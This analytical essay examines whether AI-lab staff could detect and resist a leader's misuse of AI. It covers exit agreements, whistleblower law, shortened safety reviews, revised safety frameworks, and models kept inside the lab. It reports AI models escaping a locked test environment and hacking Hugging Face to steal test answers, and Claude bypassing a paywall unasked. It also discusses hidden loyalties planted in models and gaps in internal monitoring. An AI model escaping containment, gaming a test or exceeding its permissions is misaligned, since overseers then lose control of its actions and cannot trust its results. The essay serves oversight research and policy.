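Employees who leave a lab could tell the public and their former colleagues what they saw. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that made speaking out very costly.

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed on 17 May that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was most of what they owned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

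Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published documents showing that the company had given some people only seven days to sign and could also bar former staff from selling their equity. In April 2023, Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. This doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, but it shows he had the chance to find out.

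On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a departure agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from the clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that July that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

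The ban on mentioning the agreement may have done as much harm as the ban on criticism. Current employees could not learn from former colleagues that the terms existed, so they could not object to them or suspect that a former colleague had been pressured into silence. Once a few people disclosed the terms, OpenAI withdrew them within a week. Staff and outsiders could recognise this wrong but had not known about it.

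### The Right to Warn letter and legal protection

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

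The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

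California has since adopted part of the second. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report, including the chief executive, does not get the summary.

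The law also forbids retaliation against people who report to the state attorney general or federal regulators, but it covers few employees and few dangers. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who administers access to the weights might see a strange request from the chief executive and not qualify for protection. Amendments also removed contractors from the law's protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that such late changes weakened the law.

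SB 53 generally protects employees who report a danger only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A chief executive who gradually escaped the board's control might not cause harm on that scale. Employees can also report violations of SB 53, and other California law protects people who report lawbreaking, but neither protection helps much with a power grab that is lawful until its late stages.

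A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. A plan to use AI against elected government would plausibly qualify as a danger to national security. An employee who faced retaliation would have to show only that the report contributed to it, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. A company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone for making a protected report.

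Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would not protect people who refuse an unlawful order, or who go to the press after official channels fail. It would also cover a danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase the bill leaves undefined, so a company could argue that almost any response was enough. Researchers who test a lab's models for another organisation might have no protection against the lab.

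The bill had not reached a vote by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the bill's best chance. In mid-October Congress still had two versions of the defence bill, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the proposal again. A separate draft bill has its own whistleblower section but would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Californian staff might then lose some of the protection they have now.

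Speaking up remains risky. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, but those colleagues still have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

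### Whether this was normalization of deviance

OpenAI's written standard was its promise to publish, and each departure from it went further than the last. Each new decision also started from the previous one. In 2019 people argued over whether OpenAI should release a whole model, and in 2023 over whether it should even reveal a model's size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now routinely keep the size of their leading models secret, and this causes little fuss.

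Staff turnover and growth probably made secrecy easier to accept. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand two years later, so most of its staff joined after the GPT-4 report. Secrecy was already normal when they arrived, so they did not have to get used to the change. A survey asking employees who joined in different years what they think a lab should publish would test this better than the public record can.

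But people noticed nearly every step. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 caused "a fair amount of controversy", according to The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI was now selling a text generator after withholding an earlier one for fear of misuse. After GPT-4, critics suggested that OpenAI change its name, according to Fortune (2023). DeepMind's own scientists complained to a newspaper. These reactions don't resemble those of a group that has stopped noticing departures from its standard.

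OpenAI also had defensible reasons. Keeping a model from criminals is easier than taking it back from them, and a company that publishes its best methods gives them to less careful rivals. NASA had no comparable reason to want damaged seals. Sutskever also said the old standard had been a mistake, rather than trying to fit secrecy within it.

On balance, this looks more like an open dispute that the advocates of publication lost, with newcomers then accepting the result, than like normalization of deviance. That counts against premise 3, that no step looks alarming, but it is little reassurance about the conclusion, since the change continued despite the objections. Most of the critics were outsiders who could complain but had no way to refuse.

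The 2016 email casts some doubt on the idea that nobody planned the change. OpenAI's leaders expected to become less open and saw openness as useful for recruiting in the meantime, so people who joined before the Charter may have relied on a promise that leaders privately thought was temporary. This falls short of engineered escalation, because the email contains no plan to divide the change into small steps, and OpenAI announced the general direction in its Charter before it withheld GPT-2.

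### How secrecy affects the judgment of later steps

Secrecy reduces what employees can see of every later change at a lab. Most other kinds of drift don't have this effect. For example, if a lab relaxes its spending rules, staff can still notice when it relaxes its security rules.

The moving-baseline model gives a rough estimate of this effect. With the alarm set at 10 and a baseline that moves halfway after each step, a leader needed 20 steps of 5 to go from 0 to 100 unnoticed. If secrecy hides three-quarters of each step, the leader can do it in five steps of 20, because the employee still sees only 5 each time. Secrecy also makes a good memory less useful. An employee whose baseline never moves would object to the first step of 20 if he saw all of it, but if he sees only a quarter of each step, he doesn't object until the third, when control has reached 60.

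When a lab keeps more secrets for good reasons, concealment also becomes less suspicious. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an employee thinks there is a 2% chance of a power grab. He asks who can change a model's training without a second approval, and managers refuse to tell him. Assume they would refuse 90% of the time if they were hiding a power grab. At an open lab, where innocent managers refuse only 5% of such requests, his estimate should rise to about 27%. At a lab where innocent managers refuse 60% of them, it should rise to only about 3%.

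Whistleblower laws cannot make up for this secrecy, because when labs restrict information to small groups, fewer people have anything to report. But labs could protect most of their trade secrets and still tell staff what they need to know to judge their leaders. A rival gains a lot from learning how a company trained its model, but very little from learning how many people must approve a change to the model's goals, whether the chief executive can use the model without being logged, or who can waive these rules. A lab could therefore post this information where every employee can read it.

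## Shortened and bypassed safety reviews at AI labs

The leading AI labs have become secretive, but they have promised in writing to review new models for safety, so staff and outsiders can compare what a lab did with what it said it would do. Most of the known departures from these promises come from OpenAI, whose former employees have talked to reporters more than those of other labs. Other labs may have followed their rules more closely, or their staff may have disclosed less.

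### How a safety review works

A review starts with evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some are automated sets of problems. In others, known as red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. The lab compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that links each level of danger to the safeguards the lab must have.

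OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

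At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI usually publishes the test results in a system card.

This process can warn the leaders and leave a record, but only the board can overrule them. None of the three areas covers misuse of a model by the people who run the lab. Testers with enough time might still discover a model's hidden loyalty, so a leader who had put it there would have a reason to keep the review short.

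### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then admitted that Bing had used an early version of the model and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

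OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by chance. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts how an employee stopped a director in a hallway and asked whether the board knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it in the long board meeting that had just ended. The employee had recognised the breach and reported it to someone with authority over the chief executive, but after the test had begun.

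The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version released in November 2023, was about whether it needed the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea. This may have been a misunderstanding, and exempting a variant of an approved model might be reasonable. But an employee who heard only that the lawyers had cleared the release would have had no reason to object.

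Both episodes contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman before they dismissed him that month. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, so most of the employees who demanded Altman's return probably knew nothing about either episode.

### From months of testing to days

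OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and had its first major chance to use it the following spring, with GPT-4o. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a July 2024 Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

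An OpenAI spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Another representative told the Post that this was "not the best way to do it". The framework set no minimum time for testing, so a one-week review did not in itself breach it.

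The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. It released the model in mid-May, so some of this testing took place after the public could already use it. OpenAI published the system card in August.

By April 2025 short reviews seemed to be normal. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

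OpenAI's reply, a reasonable defence, was that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its 2025 framework, the company explains that new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needs quick tests it can repeat for each release, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests.

Whether faster testing can make up for a shorter review depends on what the testers are looking for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Suppose, for illustration, that testers find a certain kind of flaw at a steady rate, taking two months on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. To have a 95% chance within a week, they would have to work 26 times as fast. Automation could easily achieve that for test questions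 somebody has already written. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which could include a loyalty deliberately hidden in the model.

Some labs also released models in 2025 without the usual safety documents. The reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research came late. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In July Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and published a model card only in August. The labs may still have run the tests, but without a report most employees, like the public, have no way to check.

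### Disputes over OpenAI's rules in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The safeguards its framework lists for such a model include protection against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) when the company uses the model widely in-house. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping this protection. OpenAI replied that the protection was required only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate alone for long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

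The framework does use the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. The rule had been unclear from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, says that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. Employees can hardly be expected to recognise a breach of a rule when careful readers disagree about what it requires.

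A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI revealed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had together broken out of a locked test environment. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical capability, for which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached that level, and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought they had, but accepted that the threshold was vague enough to dispute.

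OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a shortened New York Times story. The employees said no new protections followed.

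The Times saw the messages, so its account does not rest only on people's later memories. Of everything in the public record of AI labs, this case most closely resembles Challenger. A few people recognised the danger and told managers, who put the schedule first. Premise 3, that no step looks alarming, was false for those two employees. It is not known how many colleagues shared their concern.

By mid-August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this but agreed that separate leaders now handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, all reporting to one head of safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Specialists may do each job better but may be less likely to notice a problem that spans their areas, which is how structural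 secrecy worked at NASA.

### Changing the rules

When a lab breaks a rule, the rule is still there for employees to point to. When it rewrites the rule, an employee who checks the current document will find that everything is in order, unless he also looks up the old one. OpenAI's framework changed in several ways between its first two versions:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
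| Release | Only if the risk is Medium or lower after safeguards | A High model may come out once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the risk is High or lower after safeguards | At Critical, OpenAI halts until it has "specified" adequate safeguards |
| Testing during training | At least whenever effective computing power doubles | Quick repeatable tests, with periodic deeper studies |
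| Persuasion | A tracked risk | No longer tracked |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |

To use the clause about rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2025 version also tightened some rules. For example, it added the protection against misaligned models inside the company that caused the dispute in February 2026.

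Of OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework, dropping persuasion matters most for a power grab. The 2023 version rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which would be very useful to someone seeking political power. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI made the change openly, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported it the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out a change that got less attention. The company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of all its models, and had left this out of its list of changes.

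Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in a similar way. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between some tests from three months to six. It also disclosed a small breach of the old schedule, under which it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The longer interval allows similar delays in future.

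In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into effect for a new model. The company no longer had to protect the model's weights against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees this covered, and that a lab should not weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. A leader who wanted to steal or secretly alter a model would most need to recruit these same employees.

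The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals kept going. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

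Labs have good reason to revise these documents. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" in 2023, when nobody could have written sensible rules for models that did not yet exist. Barkett and colleagues' test looks at what prompted a revision, and by that test the record is mixed. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause both respond to competition, which suggests normalization. OpenAI's next revision suggests learning instead, because it responds to a safety failure.

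### Slowing down in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that gave its stronger models access to tools. The monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In the same paper, OpenAI promises to revise the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach Critical and that the company was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

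This counts against the simple story that each departure makes the next one easier. NASA grounded the shuttle only after losing a crew, whereas OpenAI stopped after an attack that, as far as is known, killed nobody, even though stopping set it back considerably. Still, the company acted because of the incident, not because two employees had predicted the problem.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the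 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is good evidence that AI labs sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure. But Anthropic chose to delay nine months after giving up its firmer promise to pause. Staff could have cited that promise to leaders who did not want to stop, whereas a voluntary delay lasts only as long as leaders support it. Adler made a similar criticism of an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

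### How staff reacted

The best-known protests came in 2024, when several people left OpenAI, though not all of them left in protest. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever left on friendly terms. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had gone. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left in October, saying that no leading lab was ready. His reasons for leaving included wanting more freedom to publish.

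In 2025, testers complained anonymously to the Financial Times. When xAI released Grok 4, Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", which was less risky than criticizing his own employer. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, though he did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule.

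The largest response was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies initially signed it, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

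Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that Pachocki and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed the statement, and that OpenAI endorsed the idea. Altman said around the same time that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not refuse any work or accuse their employers of breaking a rule. Many of them clearly recognised a danger, but signing a statement that the chief scientist also signed is little evidence of whether someone would defy him.

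### Whether objections weakened over time

If staff had grown used to deviations from the rules, their objections should have weakened as the deviations continued. The evidence for this is mixed. Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, and over 1,300 signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. But the two are hard to compare, because the earlier letter criticised the signatories' own employers and several of them signed anonymously. Prominent resignations over safety peaked at OpenAI in 2024, which would suggest that objections have since weakened.

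Neither count can settle the question. The events differed greatly in seriousness, and a cyberattack by a lab's own models would worry even people who had become comfortable with one-week reviews. The workforce also grew several times over, so the number of objections could rise while the share of employees who objected fell. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms discouraged former staff from speaking, so some earlier protests may have gone unheard. The people most likely to object had often already left. If ten of a hundred employees would object to a shortened review and eight of them resign after the first one, only two are left to object to the next, even though nobody's standards have changed.

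It would be fairer to compare reactions to the same kind of departure over time. The one-week review of GPT-4o drew complaints inside OpenAI, and one of the company's representatives regretted it. A year later testers were still calling short reviews reckless, so at least some of them had not come to accept them. By then, however, the company's official baseline had moved, and it was defending fast testing as an improvement rather than apologising for it.

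Labs could learn more from the anonymous reporting channels that California has required since January 2026. A lab could compare the number of complaints with the size of its workforce and the number of exceptions it makes to its own rules. It could also describe the GPT-4o review to employees, without naming the model, and ask whether they would object. If employees who joined after 2024 objected less than earlier hires, that would suggest newcomers had started from a lower baseline. If long-serving employees objected less than they had in an earlier survey, that would be much closer to what premise 2 predicts.

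## The growing use of models kept inside the lab

Labs review models mainly before release, so a model that stays inside the company may get much less scrutiny. Leaders could use it for months before the public, or even most of the staff, saw what it could do.

### What a small group could gain

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report on internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one. Labs train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. An internal model may also have permission to run code on the company's computers and to change how it trains or monitors the next model.

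People inside the lab may be able to write the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every request. An employee who controlled the prompt could tell the model to always act in his interest. In early 2025, the system prompt for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Members of the public discovered this by questioning the chatbot, which they could not have done with an internal model.

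A lab might give everyone access to a new model, or only certain teams, or only its leaders. Stix and colleagues think leader-only access would leave "little to no meaningful oversight" if those involved had signed strong confidentiality agreements. In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may intend to misuse it from the start, or begin misusing it gradually through "benign mission creep". Outsiders who watch for new data centres might notice nothing, because better software can produce large gains on the same hardware.

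Stix and colleagues had little evidence of how long labs kept models to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Stix and colleagues also predicted that competition might lead labs to hold back their best models, perhaps permanently. That has only partly happened. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. But labs also have models stronger than the ones they sell, including the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

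### From coding help to research

In 2024, AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code. By early 2026 it was doing most of the programming at Anthropic, and labs were also using models to generate training data, tune settings and debug their successors.

The best evidence of the effect on research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

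METR based this largely on a single score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

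This is close to a hypothetical case that Stix and colleagues described in April 2025. They assumed that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and imagined an AI system that helped researchers cut it to a ninth. A ninth is a third of a third, so the lab would make a normal year's progress in six months. The match is approximate because METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency.

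METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". Until it can, leaders still need researchers, who could refuse to cooperate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, by contrast found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and said that humans remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both could be true, since AI might improve the models a good deal without speeding up the whole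 process. But an employee wondering how much the company still depended on its researchers would have got two different impressions from its leaders.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

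The public could hardly have detected the acceleration on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged pace, an interpretation that the unreleased models rule out.

Anthropic had also been less certain in private than in public. In August it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out an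 important doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Employees' impressions are not a reliable substitute for this kind of data. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February risk report, but METR (2026) found that the answers provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

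METR was studying how fast research was going, not looking for a power grab, and its findings do not show what Anthropic's leaders ask the models to do. The closest it came to examining that was a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. The inspection was still unusually open by industry standards, and no law required Anthropic to allow it.

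### Restricted releases and the reasons for them

Labs sometimes release a model only to selected outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

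So the stated danger was real, and the restriction lasted about two months for models of that class. Labs have other good reasons to keep a model internal. They have to run it to test it for dangerous abilities, and they need time to build safeguards. OpenAI kept Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, internal for more than a year and used it for safety research, which Stix and colleagues call commendable.

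Public release lets millions of people discover how a model behaves. Keeping a model entirely internal removes this benefit. A restricted release preserves some of it because outside organisations use the model. However, the company chooses those organisations, and they may be looking only for software flaws.

Anthropic's latest restrictions involve the same trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November 2026 essay that announced the training delay, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause should protect the public, but while it lasts, Anthropic's own staff could be using models that outsiders cannot examine.

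### Changes that would look routine

A lab's private lead can grow without any change in its release schedule. Suppose a lab always releases models six months after its staff start using them, and its research then becomes twice as fast. Those six months now contain as much progress as a year did before. Employees who measured the lead in months would think nothing had changed, even though the best internal model was now much further ahead of the public one.

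Several other changes would also seem normal:

| Change | Ordinary reason | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using new models earlier | Faster research and more testing | Time to review a model before people rely on it |
| The public waits longer | Safeguards are not ready | Outsiders who might find a hidden loyalty |
| Fewer employees have access | Preventing theft and leaks | Colleagues who could recognise misuse |
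| Fewer people review how others use the model | AI can read far more records than people can | Someone who might question a strange request |

An employee who had accepted one of these changes for security could accept the next for the same reason. Shorter access lists would most weaken the staff as a check. If each person has a 1% chance of recognizing a power grab, as assumed earlier, cutting access from 300 people to five would lower the chance that anyone recognizes it from about 95% to about 5%.

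Using the model for a leader's private political ends would be different in kind from keeping it internal for security or to speed up research. Neither reason could explain why a chief executive had the company's best model secretly helping him control a government, so an employee who saw this would have a clear point at which to recognize the change.

Some cases are less clear, however. Companies lobby openly, and a policy team might properly use an internal model to prepare for a legislative hearing. Work that touches on politics can also be innocent. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Nobody had asked it to do so, and it obtained only aggregate figures. A reviewer who saw a request for election data would need to know who wanted it and why.

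Someone also has to see the request, and monitoring systems can help with that. But labs have built them mainly to catch AI agents that misbehave, and they have weaknesses even at that. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Even a sound monitoring system would not expose a leader who could exempt his own use from it.

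### Rules on internal use

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require companies to disclose very little about how they develop and use models internally, and most obligations begin when they release a model.

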